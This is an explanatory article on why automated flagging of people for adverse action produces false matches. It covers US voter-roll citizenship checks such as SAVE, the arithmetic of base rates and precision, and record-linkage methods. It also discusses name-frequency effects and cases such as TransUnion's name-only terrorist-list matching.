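# Base rates and false matches when automated systems flag people for adverse action

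## How automated flagging works, from database search to adverse action

Automated flagging uses software to search a large set of records for people who may face adverse action, which is any decision that takes something from a person, such as a voter registration, a welfare benefit or their liberty. A flag marks someone as a candidate for that action. Governments and companies use automated flagging because no staff could read millions of files by hand. Some flags are correct, but a false flag marks someone who should not face the action. The error behind it can occur at any point from data entry to the final notice.

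Much of the best evidence on false flags comes from US election offices, which have to keep voter rolls current as people move and die. They do much of this work, called list maintenance, by comparing the rolls with other agencies' files.

### One flag in six stages

Daniel Kim, a hypothetical voter, was born in Ohio in 1987 and has been a US citizen since birth. His state searches its voter roll for noncitizens, and a few months later he loses his registration.

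Here, the search starts from the voter roll. Kim's entry has his name, birth date, address and driver's license number, but no part of his Social Security number. Such gaps are common because federal law has applicants give a license number if they have one, and the last four Social Security digits only if they don't. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) found in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, a Bipartisan Policy Center report, that just 66% of Wyoming's voters had those four digits on file.

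The list that Kim's state searches against is a court file of people who answered a jury summons by ticking "not a citizen". The courts built that file to pick juries, and nobody updates it when a person on it later becomes a citizen. It has names and birth dates but no license numbers. Election officials rely heavily on records like these that were collected for other purposes, and several told Morse and colleagues that jury data often misidentifies new citizens.

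The third stage is record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different databases refer to the same person. The two lists in Kim's case have only name and birth date in common, so the state treats agreement on both as a match. Another Daniel Kim, born on the same day, told a court in 2019 that he was a permanent resident, and the software joins his record to the voter's. Real programs may have used even looser criteria. Votebeat (2024), a news outlet that covers elections, reported that the US solicitor general said Virginia had matched some voters on as little as a shared first and last name.

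The next step is to infer the voter's current status. The court file records that a man told a court in 2019 that he was not a citizen, but the state needs to know whether this voter is eligible today. To conclude from the file that the voter is ineligible, the state has to assume that the man's answer was true and that nothing has changed since. The software makes that assumption for every matched pair and flags the voter.

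The fifth step is human review. A county clerk gets a list of names and opens Kim's entry. The screen displays the same two records that the software compared, and they agree, so the clerk approves the flag. Clerks may also trust the computer too much, which researchers call automation bias. But even a suspicious clerk could not tell whether the flag was right without a second source, a record whose errors do not come from the database that produced the flag. Kim's passport would be such a source, but the clerk has no access to it.

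The last steps are notice and action. The county mails Kim a letter that gives him 14 days to prove his citizenship, the same period that Morse and colleagues report for Virginia. Kim has moved across town, and the letter reaches him late. The county hears nothing and cancels his registration, though nobody involved has broken a rule or been especially careless. Kim finds out at the polling place in November.

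Some programs check a match before acting on it. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Maintaining Accurate Voter Rolls* describes a plan to search SAVE, a federal service that reports immigration and citizenship status to other agencies, at least once a year from 2026. The board sends each voter's name, birth date and last four Social Security digits. If SAVE returns a voter as a noncitizen, the board looks for other records that contradict the result, and the voter gets a chance to correct the information before removal. In Texas, the state runs the search and county officials judge the resulting flags. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *List Maintenance Activity Involving Potential Non-United States Citizens* (2025), the state compared its roll with SAVE and began sending records to the counties on 16 October 2025, along with a new form for requesting proof of citizenship.

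### Counting right and wrong flags

One false flag is not enough to judge a search by. Suppose that the roll in Kim's state holds 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 really are noncitizens, and that the search flags 1,000 names. These counts are also invented:

| | Noncitizens, who should lose the registration | Citizens, who should keep it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,990 | 999,000 |
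| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of the searched population that is truly subject to the action, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The false positive rate is the share of flagged people among those who should keep their registration, here 910 of 999,900, or about 0.09%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 1,000, or 9%.

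These rates are easy to confuse. The firm that sold the software could truthfully advertise that it wrongly flags fewer than one citizen in a thousand, dividing the 910 people wrongly flagged by all citizens on the roll. A clerk who works through the results will find that 91 names in every 100 are wrong, because that rate divides the same 910 people by all flags. How much the two rates differ depends on the base rate.

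At first, the state knows only that the search flagged 1,000 people. To learn that 90 of them are noncitizens and 910 are citizens, someone has to check the flags against better evidence, because running the same search again won't separate the two groups. To find the 10 noncitizens the search missed, someone would have to check people it never flagged.

### False matches and stale records

Daniel Kim lost his registration through a false match, in which the software joined the records of two different people. A flag can also be false because it rests on a stale record, one that belongs to the right person but is out of date or incomplete. Suppose Kim had been born in Seoul, answered that jury summons himself in 2019 as a permanent resident, become a citizen in 2022 and registered to vote the same week. The software would have linked the right records, but the flag would still be false because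 the 2019 record predates his citizenship.

Swift and Huang (2025), in *The 'SAVE' Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens*, a paper for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, draw the same line. False matches become a serious risk when the two datasets have no identifying number in common, since plenty of people share a full name and a birth date. Staleness survives even a perfect match. Swift and Huang cite a federal count of more than 7.9 million people naturalized in a decade, and any of them could have left an old noncitizen entry in some agency's file. (How many did is a separate question, which that count can't answer.)

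The two faults need different fixes. More identifying detail, such as full Social Security numbers in both files, would have prevented the first Kim from being linked to the other man. For the second Kim, the same numbers would only confirm the link and make a false flag look stronger. His case needs newer information, such as a naturalization record. Even comparing dates would help, since a man who was a noncitizen in 2019 and registered in 2022 could have naturalized in the three years between.

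Fresher data may not help the first Kim, though. If the agency looks up the other man's current status, it will get an accurate answer about the wrong person. The first Kim also can't fix the problem by asking the court to correct its file, because the entry is true of the other man.

Some false flags fit neither description. Morse and colleagues quote a warning from the National Conference of State Legislatures that people sometimes fill in the jury form falsely to avoid serving. Such an entry was false from the start, but in practice it needs the same repair as a stale record. The record is matched to the right person but its content is wrong, so the agency has to check another source.

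### What "automated" covers

The software that produces a flag can be as simple as a fixed rule listing the fields that must match. Crosscheck, a defunct program that compared voter rolls across states, used first name, last name and date of birth. Statistical scoring is more flexible because it gives each matching field a weight, higher for a rare surname than for a common one, and flags pairs whose total passes a threshold. A learned model works out its own weights from past cases, such as old benefit claims that investigators had labeled as fraud, and applies them to new cases. Face recognition turns photographs into sets of numbers and looks for the closest sets, so it matches people by facial resemblance instead of by name.

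Most documented voter-roll programs use fixed rules or database lookups, not learned models. SAVE is a lookup that queries other federal databases about a person and returns a status. Its workings are not fully public. Swift and Huang wrote in August 2025 that the government had not explained how it had joined Social Security data to the immigration data behind SAVE. Morse and colleagues raise the possibility of "fuzzy" name matching, which can accept "Jonathan" or even "Jack" for "John", and note that without published thresholds nobody can tell how much it reduces accuracy.

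This limits how far the evidence from voter rolls applies to other systems. Rare targets, uncertain links and reviewers with too little information cause problems with any software, so the voter-roll evidence on them should carry over fairly well. It is a poor guide to faults found only in learned models, such as learning the mistakes in their training cases.

### The federal rules for removing voters

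The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 covers 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration* notes that Congress has made few significant changes to it since. Its removal rules are in the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title. A state may remove voters who ask to be removed, have died, or have moved out of the registrar's jurisdiction. It may also remove people disqualified under state law because of a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. It may not remove someone merely for failing to vote.

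Voters suspected of having moved get the most protection. Unless the voter confirms the move in writing, the state must send a notice by forwardable mail with a prepaid return card. It may then cancel the registration only if the voter neither answers nor votes through the second general federal election after the notice. If the notice is mailed in March 2025, the state must wait until after the November 2028 election.

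The Act relies on this delay rather than on a standard of proof. As Morse and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court held in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018) that a state needs no "particular quantum of evidence" of a move to begin the process. An undeliverable postcard and a new address on a driver's license both start the same waiting period.

States must also finish any program that systematically removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election, so that wrongly removed voters have time to get back on the roll. For the November 2026 midterms, this "quiet period" began on 5 August (Lo, 2026, *A federal law bans late voter roll purges*, NPR). During this period, states may still remove voters because of death, conviction or incapacity, or at the voter's own request.

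The Act sets no specific procedure for removing suspected noncitizens. They don't get the notice or the two-election wait that movers get, which is why Virginia could give them 14 days to respond. Courts and officials also disagree about whether the 90-day limit applies to these removals. On the first day of the 2024 quiet period, Virginia's governor ordered daily removals, and the state then canceled more than 1,600 registrations, including some belonging to citizens, according to News From The States. Federal judges found that the program likely violated the Act, but the Supreme Court let it continue without giving reasons.

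Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio now argue that the limit does not cover noncitizens, and that their checks are not "systematic" because they are individual. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already disputed the Justice Department's view that the limit applies to every systematic removal. A federal appeals panel rejected Arizona's arguments in 2025. The Supreme Court has taken up that case, *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*, and its *October Term 2026* (2026) calendar lists oral argument for 8 December 2026.

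### Why voter rolls make good evidence

False flags are easier to study in voter rolls than almost anywhere else, partly because of some of the same rules. The rolls list about 174 million registered voters, by the count Swift and Huang use, so even a rare error produces enough cases to examine. They are also partly public. States must keep their list-maintenance records for at least two years and open them to inspection, including the names and addresses of everyone who received a mover's notice and whether they replied. The Act does not require this of benefits agencies or police forces.

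Lawsuits reveal more information. Both the Attorney General and injured voters can sue under the Act, and the claim about Virginia's name-only matches appeared in a Supreme Court brief. The best check is whether a flagged person later votes, which election offices have to track because the two-election wait depends on it. If someone flagged as having moved away votes at their old address, that is strong evidence that the flag was false.

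Turning up to vote is weaker evidence about citizenship, since a noncitizen could also do it. Public copies of the voter rolls leave out Social Security numbers and, in some states, the full birth date, so a researcher linking them to other files has the same trouble matching records as the software does. People also tend to sue over programs that went badly, so court records are a poor sample of ordinary programs.

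## Why most flags can be wrong when the target is rare

The search in Daniel Kim's state wrongly flagged fewer than one citizen in a thousand, yet 91% of its flags were wrong. Ordinary software can produce this result. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of true targets that the software flags, and the share of other people it wrongly flags. When the base rate is very low, precision can be low even if the other two rates are good.

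### The precision formula

Call the base rate *p*, the share of true cases that the search catches *s*, and the false positive rate *f*. On a roll of *N* people, *pN* should lose their registration, and the search correctly flags *psN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* should keep it, and the search wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. When the correct flags are divided by all flags, *N* cancels, which leaves:

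precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that a roll of 1,000,000 registrants includes 50 who are truly ineligible, and that the search catches 90% of them. It finds 45 and misses 5. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, the search also flags about 100 of the 999,950 eligible voters. Precision is 45 out of 145, or 31%, although the search has classified 99.99% of the people on the roll correctly. (A search that flagged nobody would do even better on that score, with 50 mistakes instead of 105.)

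| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | People misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% | 1,005 |
| 0.01% | 45 | about 100 | 31% | 105 |
| 0.001% | 45 | about 10 | 82% | 15 |

Catching more of the true cases barely improves precision. If the search with the 0.01% rate found all 50 ineligible people, its precision would rise only from 31% to 33%.

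To reach 95% precision, the search could produce at most about 2.4 false flags (45 × 0.05/0.95) alongside the 45 correct ones, which is a false positive rate of about 2.4 per million. To confirm a rate this low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the search on nearly 1.3 million people known to be eligible and get no false flags.

The 50 per million is invented, but real base rates may not be far from it. Florida's election-crimes office looked into more than 835 people and found 198 "likely noncitizens" who had illegally registered or voted, PolitiFact reported. That is about 15 per million of the state's more than 13.3 million registered voters, though the office may well have missed some. The Center for Election Innovation & Research reviewed states' disclosures about noncitizen voting and also found tiny numbers, according to NPR's *Noncitizen voting remains exceedingly rare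 new review finds* (2025). The center warned that states differ widely in how hard they have looked.

SAVE flagged about 24,000 potential noncitizens in 60 million registrations, or 400 per million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*. This suggests a higher upper limit on the base rate. If the base rate were 400 per million, the search with the 0.01% false positive rate would have a precision of 78%, not 31%. So two states with different base rates could run the same software equally well and get very different shares of wrong flags.

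The same arithmetic applies outside elections. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the risk tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent felony if released before trial. Pollanen divides *s* by *f* to get the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a true case than someone who isn't one. When 3% of defendants go on to be rearrested for violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for half its flags to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. The voter search above has a ratio of 9,000, far above what a pretrial tool would need, but its target is 600 times rarer.

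### What SAVE's accuracy figure measures

USCIS, the agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that runs SAVE, reports the system's accuracy rate to Congress. The agency has cut its target from 99% to 97%, and it reported that accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The 98% figure is neither the share of flags that are correct nor the share of voters SAVE gets right.

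SAVE flagged only about 24,000 of 60 million voters as noncitizens. If it had been wrong about 2% of those voters, it would have made 1.2 million mistakes, nearly all of them noncitizens it had missed. Nothing in the states' findings suggests that there are a million noncitizens among those voters.

The 98% figure describes the accuracy of manual checks. When SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen, a USCIS employee is supposed to look up the person's records, and the agency measures how often employees get the right answer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the method used at the time in *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017). Each month, SAVE officials took a random sample of about 385 manual responses and repeated the employees' steps to see whether they reached the same answer. In 2015, the responses were 99.16%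 accurate by this method.

This is a reasonable test of whether employees read the files correctly, but not of whether the files are right. If a naturalized citizen's file still lists them as a green card holder, the employee and the official will both report a noncitizen, and the response will count as accurate. GAO also found that USCIS did not track the accuracy of the first, automated check as an official performance measure. Officials said only that SAVE very rarely failed to return what its source databases contained.

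Even if the employees really did judge citizenship correctly 98% of the time, the precision of their flags would depend on whom they checked. If they checked all 1,000,000 registrants in the example, they would wrongly flag about 20,000 eligible voters and catch 49 ineligible ones, for a precision of 0.2%. If they checked only the 145 people whom the software had already flagged, they would keep 44 of the 45 correct flags and about 2 of the 100 false ones, for a precision of 96%.

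SAVE's results look worse than that. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that one examination found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens. Perhaps the employees' files have the same gaps as the automated search. It is also unclear how many flags are checked manually. The Washington Times describes a manual check as the normal next step, but the Fair Elections Center, an advocacy group, says that DHS documents exempt searches by Social Security number from this check.

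Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports using SAVE on voter rolls, told the newspaper that 98% was pretty good for a government program. She also praised E-Verify, another USCIS system, which employers use to check whether new hires may work in the United States. The government says E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. This figure is more useful because it is a share of the people checked, which makes it close to a false positive rate, but it doesn't give the precision. If 1% of new hires lacked permission to work and E-Verify caught 90% of them, about 82% of its flags would be correct. On the example voter roll, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false flags and 45 correct ones, a precision of 2%.

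A worker can appeal a tentative E-Verify flag before it becomes final, and the program's outside evaluator published separate error measures for tentative and final flags in 2013, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics*. A voter-roll program could also publish one error measure for the names its search returns and another for the registrations that counties cancel.

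### What a small number of flags can tell us

A low flag rate limits the false positive rate, but it doesn't show that most flags are correct. SAVE flagged 400 of every million voters searched, so its false positive rate in those searches was at most about 0.04%, even if every flag was wrong. Its precision could still have been anywhere from zero, if all 24,000 flagged people were citizens, to 100%, if they were all noncitizens.

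In practice, every flag can be wrong. *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* (Rivas) reports that DHS identified 185 Nevada voters as noncitizens, and that state officials said all of them were citizens.

People also make the opposite mistake of counting every flag as a true case. Lucas (2026), in *10 States Checked Their Voter Rolls With a DHS Database*, wrote that 25 states had "found 28,000 noncitizens", which would be right only if precision were 100%. DHS itself claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states. It later indicated to states that the data was preliminary, according to Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*.

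### Who gets the false flags

A false positive rate is an average, and in a citizenship search some groups of voters face a much higher rate than others. Suppose that 60,000 of the million registrants in the example are naturalized citizens, and that they receive 90 of the 100 false flags. The overall false positive rate is 0.01%, but the rate for naturalized citizens is 0.15%, or one person in 667. For all other eligible voters it is about 0.001%, or one in 94,000, so naturalized citizens are wrongly flagged at about 140 times the rate of other eligible voters.

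These numbers are invented, but USCIS's account of its errors suggests a similar pattern. The agency told Congress that common cases include people born abroad as citizens who never got an official record of their citizenship, and people who came as children and became citizens through a parent without updating their files. Anthony Nel, a Texas voter, fits the second description. He came from South Africa at age 8 and became a citizen at 16, when his parents naturalized. SAVE flagged him anyway, and his county temporarily canceled his registration while he waited for a new passport, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Texas Tribune described a similar case in the same county involving Sofia Minotti, a naturalized citizen born in Argentina.

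A higher false positive rate for a group doesn't necessarily mean lower precision, though. In the example, the 50 ineligible people are noncitizens, so they were almost certainly born abroad. Among registrants born abroad, the search produces 45 correct flags and 90 false ones, so its precision is 33%, about the same as overall. (For simplicity, this assumes that every foreign-born voter flagged by mistake is a naturalized citizen.) Among registrants born in the United States, all 10 flags are false. Officials could use a reliable record of birthplace to clear those 10 people at once, but not the 90 eligible voters born abroad.

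Pollanen offers a general explanation for gaps like this. Many pretrial risk tools count markers in a person's record, such as earlier arrests, and flag anyone with enough of them. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will pick up more markers even when they are no more violent than anyone else, so more of them will be flagged by mistake. In one calculated example, this made precision six times lower for the heavily policed group, although both groups had the same base rate. Naturalized citizens have a comparable problem because, unlike most people born in the country, they have immigration files that can go out of date.

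### Searching the same roll again

The search has run only once so far. A new Ohio law requires the secretary of state to check registrations at least monthly, and the ACLU of Ohio is challenging it. A federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE in June 2026, but the Supreme Court let the government use it again in September, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

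The harm from repeating a search depends on why its errors happen. If each monthly search made independent errors at a rate of 0.01%, the searches would wrongly flag about 1,200 eligible voters over a year instead of 100. Later searches would also have fewer ineligible registrants to find. Once the state had removed the 45 found by the first search, only 5 would remain. A second search would catch 4 or 5 of them and wrongly flag another 100 eligible voters, so its precision would be about 4%.

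Real mistakes tend to repeat, because a stale record that causes a false flag in January will probably cause the same one in February. Most of the later flags would therefore be on the same people. A state that keeps a list of voters it has cleared can ignore the repeats. Without that list, the same citizen may have to prove their citizenship each time they are flagged. New false flags will still appear as people register, naturalize or change their names, so the yearly total should fall between 100 and 1,200.

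Adding more data about each person can increase false matches, much as adding more searches can. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that tracks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited or purchases made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each fact, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The average innocent person has 5 matches by chance, and about 226 in every million innocent people have at least 15. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10^35, but the system counts matches on any of the 1,000 facts.

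If the system tracked 2,000 facts and kept the cutoff at 15, the same calculation shows that it would flag about 83,000 innocent people per million. The model assumes that matches are independent, and SAVE doesn't count coincidences this way, so these figures don't transfer to voter rolls. But the general risk applies to any program that flags people for a hit in any one of several databases. Jenks wants the government to link tax data to SAVE and wants more states to share their records. Whether that would help depends on whether officials use the new data to contradict false flags or to generate more of them.

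### Dead registrants are a more common target

SAVE also checks for registered voters who have died. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported about 384,000 possibly deceased people in about 67 million registrations, or roughly 5,700 per million, which is 14 times the rate for potential noncitizens.

Suppose both searches had a false positive rate of 0.01%, so that each produced about 100 false flags per million voters. With 5,700 death flags and 400 noncitizen flags, precision would be about 98% for the death search and 75% for the noncitizen search. A clerk working through the death list would rarely see an error and might conclude that the software was much better at finding dead people than noncitizens, even though both searches wrongly flagged eligible voters at the same rate.

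A search with high precision can still hurt many people. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a search of 67 million registrations would list about 6,700 living voters as dead. Domingo Garcia, a 68-year-old lawyer in Dallas who has voted regularly for 50 years, suspects he was listed as dead when election officials canceled his registration without explanation. The actual rate for deaths could be higher or lower, since a search for dead voters uses different records and makes different mistakes.

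### The case for an imprecise search

A search can be worth running even if most of its flags are wrong. In the main example, the search clears 999,855 people, only 5 of whom are ineligible. Among the 145 it flags, nearly one in three is ineligible, compared with one in 20,000 on the full roll. An office using the search would therefore have to open about three files to find one ineligible voter, instead of about 20,000 if it checked names at random.

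Medicine accepts this kind of trade. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives a well-known example about mammograms. Suppose that the test catches 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and that 1% of the women screened have cancer. Then only about 7% of those who test positive once have the disease. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, this surprises many physicians, who often give the 80% figure instead. Doctors can still defend the screening, because a positive mammogram leads to more tests and not straight to surgery. (Even so, researchers still debate how useful it is.)

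Republican officials defend SAVE in a similar way. They told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration doesn't present its searches as foolproof and that a flag marks a registration for further investigation. This is a good argument if the investigation uses a second source and happens before the registration is canceled. In that case, county staff might spend some time checking the 100 eligible voters in the example, and those voters might never know that the search flagged them.

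It works much less well when the flag itself triggers the cancellation. Under Ohio's new law, a local board must cancel a registration without delay once the secretary of state tells it that the voter is a noncitizen. If a board canceled every registration that the example search flagged, it would remove 45 ineligible people and 100 eligible ones. Frank LaRose, the secretary of state, says voters' rights are safe because anyone can restore their registration immediately by showing proof of citizenship, but those 100 people would have to find out that they had been removed and show that proof before they could vote.

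## How software decides that two records belong to one person

The examples so far used invented false positive rates. When software compares two lists, an office can estimate part of the real rate in advance, because many false matches are coincidences in which two people have the same details in every field the software checks. The number of coincidences depends on which fields the lists share, how many people are on them and how common their names are.

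### Exact rules and shared birthdays

The name-and-birth-date rule in Daniel Kim's state is less strict than it sounds because the software compares many pairs of people. Two Daniel Kims picked at random almost certainly have different birth dates, but with many pairs, a shared date becomes more likely.

Suppose that 1,000 voters have the same full name. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their births are spread evenly over 60 years, there are about 21,915 possible birth dates, so each pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a birth date. A rule that matches records on full name and date of birth would therefore wrongly join about 499,500 / 21,915 ≈ 23 pairs. With 2,000 voters it would wrongly join about 91, because doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

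McDonald and Levitt used this reasoning in 2008 to estimate how many people had voted twice in New Jersey in the 2004 presidential election. According to *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020), McDonald and Levitt found 884 pairs of vote records with the same name and birth date, simulated how many pairs chance alone would produce, and concluded that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. By that estimate, about half of the matches were coincidences.

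Their simulation spread birthdays evenly over the year, but birthdays in real records cluster. In a national file of 2012 vote records, Goel and colleagues found that 14% had a birthday on the first of a month, although only about 3% of days are firsts. Election officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one. If 140 of the 1,000 voters in the example had first-of-the-month birthdays, the expected number of coincidences would rise from 23 to about 31. Names also go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name are often close in age. If all 1,000 people had been born within the same 20 years, the expected number would be 68. After allowing for patterns like these and for clerical errors in the voting records, Goel and colleagues estimated that the true number of double votes was less than a tenth of what the older method suggests.

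Requiring the last four digits of a Social Security number to agree as well can remove nearly all the coincidences. Those digits have about 10,000 possible values, so the 23 chance pairs would fall to about 0.002, or one pair in every 440 groups of this size. The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs this kind of check for states verifying voters' details. According to the SSA's *Weekly Data for Help America Vote Verification (HAVV) Transactions by State* (2025), only 759 of 5.1 million successful matches that year pointed to more than one person.

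Swift and Huang warn that plans to let SAVE search on four digits instead of nine will create many more opportunities for false matches. Four digits are worse than nine but far better than none, as long as the name and full birth date must also match exactly. False matches become more likely if the software allows for typing errors in those fields.

### Giving each field a weight

Exact rules also miss people whose names differ between the two files. Statistical scoring can tolerate such differences if the other fields agree strongly enough. The idea of giving rare values more weight dates to Howard Newcombe in 1959, according to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*. *Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) turned the idea into a general method that many linkage programs still use. Elections Canada first used software based on this method to update the national voter register, according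 to *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018).

The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people marry, use nicknames and make typing mistakes. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair gets a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. The software then adds up the weights. Here are some plausible values:

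| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/21,915 | about 21,260 | 14.4 | −5.1 |

A pair that agrees on every field scores 30.8, which means that such agreement is about 1.8 billion times likelier if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. The odds that the pair is true, meaning that both records belong to one person, are much lower because true pairs are rare. Suppose that each list has 1,000,000 people and that 50,000 people are on both. The lists form a trillion pairs, of which 50,000 are true, so the odds that a random pair is true are about 1 to 20 million before the software compares any fields. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 billion gives odds of about 91 to 1 that a pair that agrees on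 every field is true.

The same calculation shows what happens to pairs that agree on only two fields:

| Fields that agree | True pairs | False pairs | Odds that the pair is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41,470 | 456 | 91 to 1 |
| Surname and birth date only | 4,610 | 45,200 | 1 to 10 |
| First name and birth date only | 2,180 | 456,000 | 1 to 209 |
| Both names only | 1,280 | about 10 million | 1 to 7,800 |

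Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and clerks review the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that for any chosen limits on false matches and missed matches, no other rule based on the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs for the clerks.

The middle band can still be very large. If the office sent clerks every pair that agreed only on surname and birth date, they would have to review about 50,000 pairs to find 4,600 true matches, and they would need a second source. Fellegi and Sunter doubted the value of linkage if a large share of pairs needed manual work.

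The odds also depend on how many people are on both lists. If only 500 were, the software would find about 415 true pairs that agreed on all three fields, but the same 456 false ones. More than half of its best matches would be wrong, even though the weights hadn't changed. This is the base-rate problem, with pairs of records in place of people. Goel and colleagues faced an extreme case because double voters are so rare. They estimated that two vote records with the same name and birth date had less than a 5% chance of belonging to one person. Other researchers had accepted matches between voter files at thresholds of 75% to 95%, far above that estimate.

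Comparing a trillion pairs would take too long, so the software usually sorts records into blocks, such as people born in the same year, and compares only within each block. It misses a true pair if a typing error has put the two records in different blocks. Adding the weights assumes that coincidences in different fields are independent. But two people who share the surname Rodriguez are more likely than average to share the first name Maria, so agreement on both names should count for less than the sum of their weights.

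### Why common names get more errors

In the example, *u* for surnames was 0.001, an average over all names. If a pair agrees on a surname ten times as common as average, *u* is 0.01 and the odds of a true match fall from 91 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Software that uses one average weight for all surnames would still put the odds at 91 to 1. Fellegi and Sunter's paper includes formulas for separate weights, which always count agreement on a rarer name for more.

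Some ethnic groups share fewer names than others, so their members are falsely matched by chance more often, even if their records are just as accurate. Take two groups of 100,000 voters, with births spread over the same 60 years. In the first, every full name belongs to 100 people, and in the second, every full name belongs to 1,000. A rule that matches records with the same full name and birth date would produce about 226 chance pairs in the first group and 2,280 in the second. Although the software applies the same rule to everyone, voters in the second group are about ten times as likely to end up in a false match.

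Frequency weights reduce this gap in false matches but still treat the two groups differently. Under a rule that accepts only pairs with odds of at least 20 to 1, the software would link the pair with the rarer surname and send the pair with the more common surname to a clerk. People with common names would face fewer wrongful links and more reviews. If the office had no clerks and dropped uncertain pairs, it would also miss more true matches for people with common names.

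How often different people share both a name and a birth date can vary greatly by name. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, counted 12,553 registered voters named Maria Rodriguez, the 17th most common full name in their national file. If those voters' birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 3,600 pairs of them would share a full birth date by chance.

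### When lists have too few fields

Pettigrew and Komisarchik wanted to know what would happen if a federal election commission led by Vice President Mike Pence looked for duplicate registrations nationwide. The commission had asked states for their voter records, but 22 states refused and 17 others offered only public data, often without full birth dates or any part of a Social Security number.

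The two researchers started with a commercial file of more than 150 million voters, in which no two records had the same name and full birth date. They removed part of the birth date and compared the file with itself. Every match was false, because they had built the file without duplicates.

| Birth information left in the file | Chance that a random voter falsely matches someone else |
|---|---|
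| Month and year | 13.6% |
| Year | 36.2% |
| Decade | 58.6% |

Matching records on name and birth year alone made it appear that Pence had registered eight times and cast seven ballots in six states, but each registration belonged to a different man.

This test isolates the effect of missing data, but it can't show that matching on a full birth date prevents false matches. The researchers had made sure that no two records shared a full birth date, so the test would have found no false matches with full dates. In real voter files, about three million pairs of 2012 vote records have the same first name, last name and full birth date, according to Goel and colleagues.

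Some companies have matched records using even less information. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, sold an add-on to its credit reports that checked people against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion labeled the person a "potential match" on the credit report.

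In February 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his name was on a "terrorist list". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, his birth date differed from those of both people he had supposedly matched. The alert on his credit report included a birth date for one of them. TransUnion could have cleared him by comparing the dates it already had. In *Sergio Ramirez v. Transunion LLC*, the appeals court noted that TransUnion could run more accurate searches and that another court had warned it in 2010 about name-only matching.

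Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters from TransUnion over a period of less than seven months. The company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to possible lenders. The Supreme Court ruled that only those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate matching, because nobody outside the company had seen the alerts on the others. So a person with a false flag in an internal file may have to wait until it causes damage before a federal court will hear the case.

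A 2021 UC Berkeley brief argued that name-only matching disproportionately affects people of color. Name frequencies make this plausible, but the size of the effect depends on whose names are on the list.

### When the failure to match is the flag

In all these searches, a match leads to a flag. Some states have instead required new voters to match a government record, and flagged those who didn't. A typing mistake that could protect someone from a false match in the other searches can here keep them off the roll, while a coincidental match can help an ineligible applicant pass.

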